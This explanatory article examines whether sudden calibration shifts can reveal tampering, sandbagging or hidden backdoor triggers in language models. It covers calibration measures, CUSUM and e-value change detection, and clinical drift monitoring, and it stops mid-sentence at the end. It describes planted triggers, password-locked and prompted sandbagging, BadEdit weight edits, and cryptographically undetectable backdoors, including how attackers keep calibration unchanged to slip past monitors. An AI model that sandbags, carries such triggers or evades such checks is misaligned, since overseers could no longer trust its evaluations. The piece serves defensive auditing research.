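# Sudden shifts in a model's calibration as a sign of tampering, sandbagging or hidden triggers

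## What is calibration, and why might a sudden shift in it matter?

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence in its answers matches the share of those answers that are right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about seven in ten of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Likewise, if a language model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.7 are correct. Calibration differs from accuracy, which is the share of all answers that are right. A model that gets half its answers wrong is still perfectly calibrated if it gives every answer a confidence of 0.5.

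Most researchers who measure calibration want to know how far people can rely on a model's answers, but calibration may also be useful in security. Anyone who secretly alters a model has a reason to preserve its accuracy, because buyers and auditors tend to check it. They would also have to preserve the model's confidence in its answers, which the alteration can disturb by accident. An abrupt change in calibration might therefore point to a change that accuracy tests miss. How reliably it does so is much less clear, because few researchers have tried calibration as a general warning sign, and most of the relevant experiments measured a related statistic instead.

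### Two kinds of confidence

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The logarithm of a token's probability is called its log-probability, and some commercial services report log-probabilities to users. Entropy, $H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, where $p_k$ is the probability of token $k$, measures how spread out the probabilities are at a given step. It is low when one token has nearly all the probability.

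On a multiple-choice question, the probability the model assigns to its chosen letter can serve as its confidence. For longer answers, researchers often take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that an answer does not score lower merely for being long. They can also ask the model to state its confidence, and it writes something like "I am 80% sure". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that token confidence and stated confidence are not interchangeable. Either can be well calibrated while the other is not.

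Both also depend heavily on how they are measured. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, fixed the answers that five open models had given on four question sets, then read the token probability of each answer after different pieces of preceding text. The mean confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The ranking of answers by confidence also changed, with right answers separated from wrong ones much better under the original prompt, so no simple rescaling would undo the difference. Confidence also depends on whose answer the model is rating. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that some wrong answers got a confidence near zero when they came from the user and up to 60% when they appeared as the model's own. Anyone watching for a shift therefore has to hold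 the prompt and the scoring method fixed, or a harmless change of template will look like a large change in the model.

### The measures

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\hat Y$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the correct one and $\hat P$ the confidence. Nobody can check this exactly with a finite number of questions, since few answers share precisely the same confidence. The usual way round this is to sort answers into bins of similar confidence, often ten of equal width, and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots the result, with confidence along the bottom and accuracy up the side. A calibrated model lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean overconfidence and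 points above it underconfidence.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, and $N$ is the total number of answers. ECE is easy to read, but it depends on the choice of bins and is statistically biased. Even a perfectly calibrated model will usually have a small positive ECE, because the accuracy in a bin rarely matches the confidence exactly. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model can also bring its ECE close to zero by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. Such a model is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to trust.

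The Brier score and log loss do not reward that trick. The Brier score is the mean of $(\hat p_i - c_i)^2$, where $\hat p_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$ and $c_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Log loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer:

$$\text{log loss}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y_i\mid x_i),$$

with $x_i$ the question and $y_i$ its correct answer. When the only number available is the confidence in the chosen answer, one can still compute log loss on the yes-or-no matter of whether that answer is right. A right answer then contributes $-\log \hat p_i$ and a wrong one $-\log(1-\hat p_i)$. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer adds about 0.11 nats and a wrong one 2.30, so a handful of confident mistakes can move the average a good deal. Both scores are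 lowest, on average, when the probabilities match the true frequencies. They also depend on how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which means a rise in log loss need not be a loss of calibration.

A model's accuracy profile is how its accuracy varies across subjects, difficulty levels and answer positions, and measuring it requires no confidence scores. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise with a tool from educational testing. The paper uses the responses of up to 192 language models to eight safety benchmarks, counting a safe response as correct. For each question, it estimates a difficulty $b$ and a discrimination $a$ (how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker models). A model of ability $\theta$ then passes the question with probability $\sigma(a(\theta-b))$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped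 logistic function. If a model fails easy questions and passes hard ones, its pattern of responses is improbable under this formula even when its overall score looks ordinary.

### One thousand questions

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. It gives 600 of its answers a confidence of 0.9, and 540 of them are right. It gives the other 400 a confidence of 0.6, and 240 of them are right. Its accuracy is 780 out of 1,000, or 78%. In each group the share of right answers equals the confidence, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.

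Now somebody modifies the model so that its confidence on 100 answers from the first group, 90 of them right, falls to 0.4. The answers don't change, so accuracy stays at 78% and an auditor who checked only accuracy would find nothing. The 500 answers still at 0.9 remain calibrated, since 450 of them are right. But the other 100 are right 90% of the time at a confidence of 0.4, a gap of 0.5. They make up a tenth of the total, so ECE rises to 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Log loss on whether each answer is right also rises. For those 100 answers, the total log loss goes from 90 × 0.105 + 10 × 2.303 = 32.5 nats to 90 × 0.916 + 10 × 0.511 = 87.6, which raises the average over all 1,000 questions by about 0.055 nats.

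Other changes to the same model leave a different set of numbers untouched:

| What happens to the model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 78% | 0 | 0.150 | 0.464 |
| Confidence on 100 answers falls from 0.9 to 0.4 | 78% | 0.05 | 0.175 | 0.519 |
| Every answer gets a confidence of 0.78 | 78% | 0 | 0.172 | 0.527 |
| The 60 errors at confidence 0.9 all move into one subject | 78% | 0 | 0.150 | 0.464 |
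| 180 more answers are wrong, and every confidence is 0.6 | 60% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.673 |

The change in the fourth row doesn't affect any overall score in the table. Suppose the 600 confident answers cover six subjects, with 100 questions each, and the 60 errors are at first spread evenly. If all 60 errors then fall in chemistry, accuracy drops from 90% to 40% in chemistry and rises to 100% in the other five subjects. A breakdown by subject would show this, as would a separate ECE for chemistry, which would be 0.5. The example is artificial, since few tampered models would improve in five subjects, but pooling can hide smaller changes in the same way.

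Real models can also do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Guo and colleagues found that an image classifier's test error fell from 29% to 27% during a stretch of training in which its log loss got worse. On the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, the models in second and third place in November 2026 had almost the same accuracy, 46.5% and 46.4%, but calibration errors of 20 and 51 points. (The leaderboard uses stated confidence and a variant of ECE that squares the gaps before averaging.) Many models have a large calibration error, so one by itself is not a sign of tampering, sandbagging or a hidden trigger.

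### What might disturb calibration, and what might not

A backdoor is behaviour that somebody has planted in a model and that stays dormant until a trigger appears in the input. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a format or some other feature of the text. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a simple example. The model learns to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. But in a fraction of the training examples, the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", and the model learns to agree with the user's suggestion. A working backdoor of this kind makes the model follow the wrong suggestion nearly every time the phrase appears. Without the phrase, the model answers about 88% of questions correctly, the same as before.

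If the model agrees with a wrong suggestion at a confidence of 0.95, it will be badly calibrated on triggered questions, where high confidence will come with very low accuracy. The extra training might also change the model's confidence on ordinary questions, even if its accuracy there stays the same. However, the attacker wants the model to look normal when the trigger is absent, and a careful attacker can train for that. A trigger can also affect confidence without changing any answer. *Uncertainty is Fragile* (Zeng, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents a backdoor that acts only on confidence. When the trigger appears, the probabilities of the answer options move towards equality, while the top answer is supposed to stay the same. Such a backdoor disturbs calibration by design, but only on triggered questions, which is why detectors such as *ConfGuard* (2025) screen for triggered inputs while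 the model is in use.

*AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) defines sandbagging as strategic underperformance on an evaluation, whether the strategy is the developer's or the AI system's own. A model with dangerous abilities could then appear harmless in tests. Researchers have few natural cases to study, so they often use password-locked models as a stand-in. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made these by training a capable model to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contains a given password. For programming tasks, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to reproduce the poor answers of a model with 1 billion. The password works much like a backdoor's trigger, except that it switches on hidden ability instead of the usual bad behaviour.

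A model that fails on purpose might do it clumsily, by keeping the high confidence of its honest answers while giving wrong ones, or by making errors in an odd pattern. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) told three small models to underperform on ten-option questions. One of them, Llama-3-8B, complied mostly by favouring the options around E. With the options rotated, it scored 72.1% when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A, against 38.0% overall when it answered honestly. Cacioli did not measure confidence. The other two models barely underperformed and showed no such pattern. As Cacioli notes, a subtler sandbagger that chose its errors by content would not show this pattern either. If it also lowered its confidence to match its accuracy, it would look like the weaker model in the last row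 of the table, with an ECE of 0. But imitating a weaker model convincingly takes some skill, and van der Weij and colleagues report only mediocre success in training models to do it.

Tampering covers any unauthorised or undisclosed change to a model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine its behaviour) or to the system that serves it. A provider might swap in a cheaper model, or an intruder might retrain the existing one. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes the case closest to the 1,000 questions. A hypothetical lender wants to turn away certain applicants without openly rejecting them, so it trains its model to be unsure about that group while still predicting correctly. In a test on a standard income dataset, with 8.4% of the people targeted, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 84.9% and ECE rose from 0.011 to 0.023.

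The attack more than doubled the income model's ECE and barely changed its accuracy, and a calibration check is most useful in cases like this. But the resulting ECE of 0.023 is still low. The paper's face-image model had an ECE of 0.067 before any tampering. An auditor who saw only the tampered income model, without an earlier figure for comparison, would probably have called it well calibrated. The test questions also have to include the affected group, because the change appears only there. Some tampering may not affect calibration at all, because a substitute model can get different questions wrong and still be as well calibrated as the original.

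### Shifts over time, across inputs and against a reference

If a model's level of calibration is such weak evidence of tampering, sandbagging or hidden triggers, the evidence has to come from a difference in calibration. "Sudden shift" can refer to at least three kinds of difference.

One kind of shift is a difference over time. The monitor puts the same questions to the same service daily or weekly and uses change-point statistics to find when the results change. This method suits detecting tampering with a model already in use. It cannot reveal a backdoor that was there when the measurements began, unless a later question contains the trigger. It also needs calibration measurements from before the change, which outsiders will seldom find published. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6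 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

A shift can also be a difference between kinds of input, with the model and the date held fixed. The tester compares questions with and without a suspected trigger, or questions that look like a test and questions that look like ordinary use. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured a backdoor this way. They planted 250 documents in the training data of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, so that a trigger phrase would make the models write gibberish. They then measured the perplexity of the models' output, which is the exponential of the average log loss per token. Adding the trigger raised it by more than 200, where a rise of 50 already meant visibly broken text. They could make this comparison because they knew the trigger,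 which an auditor usually does not. A difference between inputs can also arise in a model that nobody has tampered with. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) reports that models with low calibration error on clean inputs became poorly calibrated when an attacker slipped misleading text into the task, without changing the weights. One type of injected text produced 36.6% accuracy at a mean confidence of 76.0%.

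The remaining comparison is between a suspect model and a reference model whose behaviour the auditor trusts. This can work on the first day, with no history and no knowledge of the trigger, but the auditor has to decide how much difference is normal. Khilar faced this problem when comparing weights rather than confidence scores. The method subtracts the trusted model's weights from the suspect's and ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the difference acts on it. Two unrelated, clean retrainings of the same model gave rankings with a correlation of 0.78, so most of what the raw ranking picked up had nothing to do with a backdoor. The trigger ranked first only after Khilar scored each token against a handful of clean retrainings. An auditor comparing calibration probably also needs several trusted models to judge whether a difference is unusual, since the ordinary training that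 turns a raw language model into an assistant can worsen calibration even as accuracy improves.

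## How can a monitor tell a real shift from chance?

A model's measured score varies even when the model stays the same. If its true accuracy is 80% and an auditor gives it 100 fresh questions a day, the daily score has a standard deviation of four percentage points and will fall below 75% roughly one day in eleven by chance. The auditor needs a rule for deciding, as results come in, when scores have stayed low for too long or fallen too far for chance to explain.

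Statisticians call this problem sequential change-point detection. The change point is the moment when the distribution that produces the measurements changes. Gary Lorden, who developed much of the early theory, wrote in a popular book that the aim is to establish "that a definite change has occurred, as opposed to normal fluctuations". *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) traces much of his early work on the subject to collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

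### The cumulative sum

The standard procedure is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for quality control. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, set it out as follows. Let $f_0$ be the distribution of the observations before the change and $f_1$ the distribution after it. For each new observation $X_n$, compute the log-likelihood ratio

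$$\ell(X_n)=\log\frac{f_1(X_n)}{f_0(X_n)},$$

which is positive if the observation is more probable after the change and negative if it is more probable before. Then update a running total that starts at $W_0=0$ and can never fall below zero:

$$W_n=\max\bigl(0,\;W_{n-1}+\ell(X_n)\bigr).$$

The alarm goes off the first time $W_n$ reaches a threshold $b$.

If a model's accuracy is 80% and an auditor wants to catch a fall to 50%, each right answer adds $\log(0.5/0.8)=-0.47$ to the total and each wrong one adds $\log(0.5/0.2)=+0.92$. The total starts at zero and can't go below it, so if the first five answers are right, wrong, wrong, right and wrong, it goes 0, 0.92, 1.83, 1.36, 2.28. The average step is −0.19 while accuracy stays at 80%, so the total keeps falling back to zero, but the average step becomes +0.22 once accuracy is 50%, and the total climbs.

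Because the running total cannot fall below zero, a long good record does not delay a later alarm. The total also lets weak evidence build up. An older method, the Shewhart chart, compares only the newest observation or batch with a limit, so it can miss a small, lasting fall for a long time if no single batch crosses that limit.

A lower threshold detects a shift sooner but raises more false alarms. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a stream of random numbers whose mean rises from 0 to 0.1 after 500 observations. The standard deviation is 1, so the shift is far too small to see in a plot. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM raised the alarm 60 observations after the change. A threshold of 1 would have detected the change sooner but also given a false alarm at observation 112.

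### How long detection takes

The usual measure of false alarms is the average run length, the expected number of observations before the first false alarm when nothing has changed. At 100 questions a day, an average run length of 10,000 means a false alarm about every 100 days.

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, made the trade-off into a precise problem, which was to minimise the worst-case expected delay for a given average run length. "Worst case" here covers both the moment of the change and the observations that happened to come before it. Lorden showed that CUSUM solves the problem to first order, meaning that its delay gets proportionally as close as one likes to the best possible as the average run length grows. That best delay is

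$$\text{delay}\approx\frac{\log(\text{average run length})}{D(f_1\,\|\,f_0)},\qquad D(f_1\,\|\,f_0)=\sum_x f_1(x)\log\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}.$$

$D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new and old distributions. It equals the average evidence that each new observation adds to the CUSUM after the change. If the threshold is the logarithm of the average run length, the delay is that logarithm divided by $D$.

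For an average run length of 10,000, the height is $\log 10{,}000=9.21$. A fall in accuracy from 80% to 50% gives $D=0.223$ nats per question, so detection takes about 41 questions. A fall from 80% to 75% gives only 0.0074 nats per question, so detection takes about 1,250 questions.

| Accuracy falls from 80% to | Evidence per question (nats) | Questions to detect, average run length 10,000 | Questions to detect, average run length 1,000,000 |
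|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.223 | 41 | 62 |
| 60% | 0.105 | 88 | 132 |
| 70% | 0.028 | 327 | 490 |
| 75% | 0.0074 | 1,250 | 1,870 |
| 78% | 0.0012 | 7,550 | 11,320 |

Making false alarms a hundred times rarer increases the detection delay by only 50%. Small shifts lengthen the delay most, because halving the size of a fall roughly quadruples the number of questions needed to detect it.

These figures are cautious. A threshold of 9.21 guarantees an average run length of at least 10,000, but when the auditor is looking for a fall to 75%, the average is actually above a million. Under a continuous random-walk approximation of the running total, lowering the threshold until the average run length is 10,000 shortens the delays to about 30 questions for the large fall and 450 for the small one, so the small fall still takes much longer to detect.

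The auditor also has to choose $f_1$ in advance. Suppose the CUSUM is set to detect a fall to 50%, but accuracy actually falls to 75%. The average step is then 0.75 × (−0.47) + 0.25 × 0.92, or −0.12, so the total still drifts downwards and the monitor will probably miss the change for a very long time. The opposite mistake is less serious, because a CUSUM set to detect a fall to 75% will still detect a fall to 50%, though in about 116 questions instead of 41. An auditor who doesn't know what tampering would do to a model should therefore set the CUSUM to detect a small shift, and should run a second one for a shift in the other direction.

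*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) shows how far a practical monitor of language-model output can fall short of the formula. The detectors had to raise an alarm as soon as a model began to make things up partway through an answer. They used 33 features of each token, including the model's log-probabilities but not its calibration. At an average run length of 100 tokens, the formula gave a delay of about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens on the hallucinations they caught, and they caught fewer than a third. Most of the gap arose because the score that the detectors added up captured less than a quarter of the evidence in the features. A CUSUM that assumed the features followed simple bell curves took 41 tokens.

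### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

An auditor could run an ordinary significance test at the 5% level on each day's fresh questions. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one over 30 days is $1-0.95^{30}$, or 79%. If the auditor instead tests all the answers collected so far each day, the chance of at least one false alarm rises more slowly, but it keeps rising. A test repeated this way at a fixed 5% level will eventually reject a true hypothesis.

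An ordinary test assumes that the sample size was fixed before anyone saw the data. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) gives the example of a forecaster who plans to check a new weather model after a year but notices a strong bias halfway through. If she tests then, the p-value is invalid because the data influenced when she stopped. If she waits, the bias may reverse in the second half of the year and cancel out in the total.

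Arnold and colleagues avoid the problem with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative random number whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. It works like the payout of a fair bet against the hypothesis. In the accuracy example, the hypothesis is that the model is still right 80% of the time. The auditor starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 after each right answer and by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 after each wrong one. If accuracy is still 80%, the expected multiplier is 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1, so the auditor can't expect to make money. A large capital is therefore evidence that accuracy has changed.

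Ville's inequality guarantees that, if the hypothesis is true, the chance that the capital *ever* reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. The auditor can therefore check the capital after every answer, raise an alarm if it reaches 20, and have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the monitor. This is a stronger guarantee than an average run length, because a CUSUM left running will eventually raise a false alarm.

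This guarantee comes with slower detection of late changes. The multipliers are the same likelihood ratios that CUSUM uses, but the capital has no floor. After 1,000 questions at 80% accuracy, it will have shrunk to about $e^{-193}$. If accuracy then drops to 50%, the capital needs nearly 880 questions to reach 20, while CUSUM needs about 41 to detect the change. To catch a change that may come at any time, the auditor has to restart the bet regularly. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) proves that detectors which restart in this way keep the delay proportional to the logarithm of the average run length, even when the new distribution is not known in advance. The constant of proportionality still grows as the new distribution approaches the old one.

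### From accuracy to calibration

Both methods can also be used to monitor calibration. The hypothesis is then that an answer given with confidence $p$ is right with probability $p$. To bet that the true probability is $q$, the auditor multiplies the capital by $q/p$ after a right answer and by $(1-q)/(1-p)$ after a wrong one. This is again a fair bet if the model is calibrated.

For the earlier model whose confidence fell from 0.9 to 0.4 on a tenth of its answers, a calibration CUSUM designed to detect exactly this change would gain $D=0.55$ nats from each affected answer, or 0.055 per question. It would need about 167 questions to reach a threshold of 9.21. The gain per question equals the rise in log loss calculated earlier, because the log loss that miscalibration adds is a Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the stated ones. In practice, the auditor would not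 know which answers were affected, so detection would take longer.

Arnold and colleagues deal with that by learning the bet from past data. They test forecasts that give a probability distribution for a quantity such as temperature. For each forecast, they compute the probability integral transform, which is the share of the distribution that lies below the value that actually occurred. If the forecasts are calibrated, the transform is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Forecasts that are too low push it towards 1, and forecasts that are too narrow push it towards both ends. At each step, the method estimates the density of the past transform values and multiplies the capital by that density at the new value. Any density on the interval from 0 to 1 has an average height of 1, so the bet is fair if the forecasts are calibrated.

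In simulations with 360 forecasts, the e-values detected miscalibration about as often as standard tests did if the tester could stop as soon as the capital crossed the limit. They detected it less often if the tester looked only at the final value.

The case study used 22 weather stations in Germany and forecasts of temperature, wind gusts and precipitation one to three days ahead. Arnold and colleagues fitted the forecasting models on data up to 2008 and tested them on about five years of later data. Three stations show what a sequential test adds:

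- In Helgoland, the evidence against the one-day temperature forecasts grew in the first half of each year and then levelled off. The forecasts were biased from January to June and fairly well calibrated for the rest of the year.
- In Schwerin, the one-day wind forecasts looked calibrated over the full period, and the final e-value was close to zero. But at the end of 2011 it had stood above 10 million. The bias had then changed direction, so the errors cancelled in the total and the bet, which had learned the old bias, lost its capital.
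- In Mannheim, the e-value for two-day precipitation forecasts rose steadily to about 100,000, because the forecasts were too narrow throughout.

Schwerin is the most relevant case for anyone looking for sudden shifts. An auditor who saw only the five-year total would have wrongly passed the forecasts, and so would one who took the low final e-value as a sign of good calibration. The crossing in 2011 remains valid evidence whatever happens afterwards.

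The choice of summary also determines which faults a test can find. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger, 2023) applied e-values to wind forecasts for many places at once, with separate summaries for the average level, the spread and the way places vary together. Likewise, a monitor of a language model may need a separate CUSUM for each subject to catch a shift in a single subject. Each CUSUM would get only a fraction of the questions, and their false alarms would add up.

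### Drift in medicine and adaptive windows

Medicine has the longest practical experience of monitoring calibration in deployed models, because doctors act on the predicted risk values. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) reviews a nine-year study of seven models that predict acute kidney injury. The models kept ranking patients by risk about as well as before, but their calibration got worse as the rate of kidney injury and its relationship to the predictors changed.

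The patients had changed while these models stayed the same, and that is enough to disturb calibration. A model trained on data from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis will tend to underestimate the risk in one where 20% do. On live traffic, a change in either the model or its users can set off a calibration alarm, and the alarm alone doesn't show which one changed. This is a strong reason to use a fixed set of questions when looking for tampering, since a change in users can't then cause the shift.

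Davis and colleagues designed a detector for clinical drift that combines a dynamic calibration curve with an adaptive window. A calibration curve plots observed frequency against predicted risk, usually for a fixed sample. The dynamic version is updated slightly after every patient, so it reflects the current relationship between the two. The gap between a patient's predicted risk and the risk on the curve gives a running measure of miscalibration, and the detector uses the adaptive window to check that measure for a rise.

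A short fixed window reacts quickly but is noisy, while a long one is steady but mixes old results with new. An adaptive window solves this problem by changing its length. As it adds observations, it repeatedly splits them into an older and a newer part, and drops the older part if the two averages differ by more than chance would explain. The window therefore grows while results are stable and shrinks after a change. The remaining data are mostly from after the change, so a hospital can use them to recalibrate its model and an auditor can use them to estimate when the change happened.

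The survey *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) compares a detector of this family that counts errors with a variant that measures the distance between one error and the next. The variant is better at finding gradual changes but more prone to false alarms from noise. The simpler error count is better for sudden changes.

### Confidence sequences that restart

A confidence sequence estimates how large a shift is, which an alarm does not. It is a series of intervals, updated with each observation, with a stated probability, such as 95%, that *all* of them contain the true value. Like an e-value, it remains valid however often the auditor looks.

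*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) used confidence sequences to compare the error rates of a model and its updated version, not their calibration. The sequence excluded the true difference at some point in only one of 4,290 simulated audits without drift, while the method allows this in up to 5% of audits.

Drift breaks this guarantee because there is no longer one true value to cover. Balachandran therefore also tested a windowed version that restarts every 2,000 observations and estimates the average difference within each window. When the data changed smoothly, the windowed version missed the true value in 0.01% of windows, while the version without restarts failed in 6.3% of cases. When the data changed in sudden bursts, the windowed version's error rate was 6.5%, compared with 15.6% without restarts. The windowed version still exceeded 5% because some bursts were shorter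 than the window.

The improvement is real, but the comparison makes the windowed version look somewhat better than it is. Its error rate is the share of windows in which it misses, and each audit contained 20 windows, so a 5% error rate per window allows about one miss per audit. An auditor who wants one guarantee for a whole year has to divide the permitted error among the windows, which widens every interval. The windowed version also did worst on sudden bursts, and a hidden trigger that appears in a few queries would look like a very short burst.

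### Labels, sample size and the baseline

Every method that tracks errors or calibration requires knowing which answers were right. Benchmark questions come with an answer key, but live traffic doesn't, and paying people to label it is expensive. Khan and Sadaoui note that detectors that compare only the distribution of the data don't need labels but tend to give more false alarms. Guan and colleagues list several statistics that need no labels, including output entropy, average confidence and prediction stability. In the example of the 100 answers, average confidence would fall from 0.78 to 0.73. A monitor could detect that fall without an answer key, but not whether accuracy had fallen by the same amount, in which case the model might be as well calibrated as before.

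If the auditor can still run the old model, Balachandran's method needs fewer labels. Where the old and new models give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so only their disagreements need labels. For harmless updates that changed more than 1% of answers, the median audit needed 327 labels, compared with 2,906 with random labelling. The main guarantee doesn't cover calibration, since two models can give the same answer with different confidence. An extension does cover scores that change smoothly with the model's output. On a yes-or-no question, for example, the squared error of a probability can't move by more than twice the change in the probability. If the probabilities have moved by 0.002 on average, the auditor knows without any labels that the Brier score has moved by at most 0.004. Log loss has no such limit, because it rises without bound as the probability of the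 correct answer approaches zero.

Sample size also affects expected calibration error (ECE), which is biased upward, and more so in smaller samples. The calibrated model in the earlier example has a true ECE of 0, but its measured ECE will average about 0.014 with 1,000 questions and about 0.043 with 100. An auditor who set a baseline with 1,000 questions and then checked 100 a day would see measured ECE roughly triple in a model that hadn't changed. The lender's tampering, by comparison, raised ECE by 0.012. Using the same number of questions and the same bins each time removes this jump, though the noise remains. The Brier score and log loss suit a running monitor better because they are plain averages, so their expected values don't depend on sample size.

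The baseline is an estimate, and small errors in it can make false alarms much more frequent. With 400 questions, the standard error of an accuracy near 80% is two percentage points. Suppose the auditor measures 80% when the true accuracy is 78%, and sets up a CUSUM to detect a fall to 75% with an intended average run length of 10,000. The real average run length will be roughly 1,700, so false alarms will come about six times as often as planned. Updating the baseline as new results arrive reduces this error, but it also hides any change that happens slowly enough, which an intruder could exploit.

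For calibration, the baseline should be the model's own past record, because a test of perfect calibration would quickly flag many untampered models. The auditor can measure how often the model is right at each level of confidence, then bet against those frequencies instead of the model's stated confidence.

The formulas above assume independent observations, and repeating the same questions can violate that assumption. A model that always answers a given question the same way provides no new evidence on the second day, so 100 repeated questions provide less evidence than 100 new ones. The auditor should instead track how many answers change and compare that with how many change when nothing has happened. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 (an OpenAI model from 2023) repeated a radiology exam after several months and chose a different answer to 25.5% of the questions. That figure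 can't establish drift by itself, since a model that picks its words partly at random will sometimes give different answers to the same question on the same day.

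## Does a hidden trigger show before it is used?

Monitoring cannot reveal a dormant backdoor if the questions never contain the trigger and the model answers them as it did before. An auditor can find the backdoor before anyone uses it only if planting it had side effects.

### Why ordinary answers stay the same

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by training a model on a mixture of ordinary examples and examples that contain the trigger. Training rewards the usual answers on the ordinary examples and the attacker's answers on the triggered ones, and a large network has enough spare capacity to learn both. Other attackers edit the weights directly. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme called TrojAI, describes one such method, BadEdit, which needs only 15 ordinary examples and a poisoned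 version of each. On two language models, with 1.5 billion and 6 billion parameters, BadEdit barely reduced performance on ordinary inputs, and the trigger's success rate was often nearly 100%.

Those results concern accuracy, but training tends to protect calibration in the same way. Classifiers and language models normally learn by minimising log loss, which penalises misplaced confidence as well as wrong answers on the ordinary examples. A careful attacker could also penalise any departure from the original model's probabilities. If the probabilities barely change, the Brier score barely changes either, by the bound given earlier for model updates.

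### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a backdoor can be undetectable in a strict mathematical sense. In their example, a bank pays a contractor to train a model for approving loans. The contractor keeps a secret key and can use it to tell any customer how to alter a few unimportant details, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves the loan.

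Let $h$ be an honestly trained model and $\tilde h$ a backdoored one. A test $A$ examines a model and outputs 1 if it judges the model to be backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test,

$$\bigl|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\bigr|\le n^{-\omega(1)}.$$

Here $n$ is a security parameter, roughly the length of the key. A test is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some power of $n$. The right-hand side shrinks faster than one over any power of $n$, so for a long key the test does essentially no better than guessing.

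The strength of the guarantee depends on the tester's access to the model:

- Under black-box undetectability, the tester can submit any inputs and see the outputs, but can't look inside.
- Under white-box undetectability, the tester has a complete description of the model, including its weights.
- Under statistic-access undetectability, the tester sees only averages, over ordinary data, of some function of the model's output and the correct answer.

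Accuracy, the Brier score and log loss are all averages of this last kind, and expected calibration error (ECE) adds up one such average per bin. An auditor who checks only calibration therefore has less information than a black-box tester, and no calibration check on ordinary questions can detect a backdoor that evades every black-box test.

Goldwasser and colleagues introduce their black-box construction with a simpler one, which divides the numbers in an input into $n$ groups and checks whether each group contains an odd or even number of non-negative values. The attacker picks a secret pattern of $n$ odds and evens. If an input matches the whole pattern, the model gives the attacker's answer, and otherwise it behaves normally. An input chosen without knowledge of the pattern matches with probability $2^{-n}$. With $n=100$, a tester who tried a billion inputs a second for a billion years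 would have about one chance in 40,000 of finding a match. The attacker can make any input match by flipping the sign of at most one number in each group.

This version has a weakness, which is that anyone who reads the network can find the pattern and use it. The full construction replaces the pattern with a digital signature. A signature scheme has a secret key, which produces a signature for any message, and a public key, which checks whether a signature is valid. Without the secret key, forging a signature is computationally infeasible. The backdoored model reads its input as three parts: some content $w$, one bit $y$ that encodes the attacker's desired answer, and a possible signature $\sigma$. It then computes

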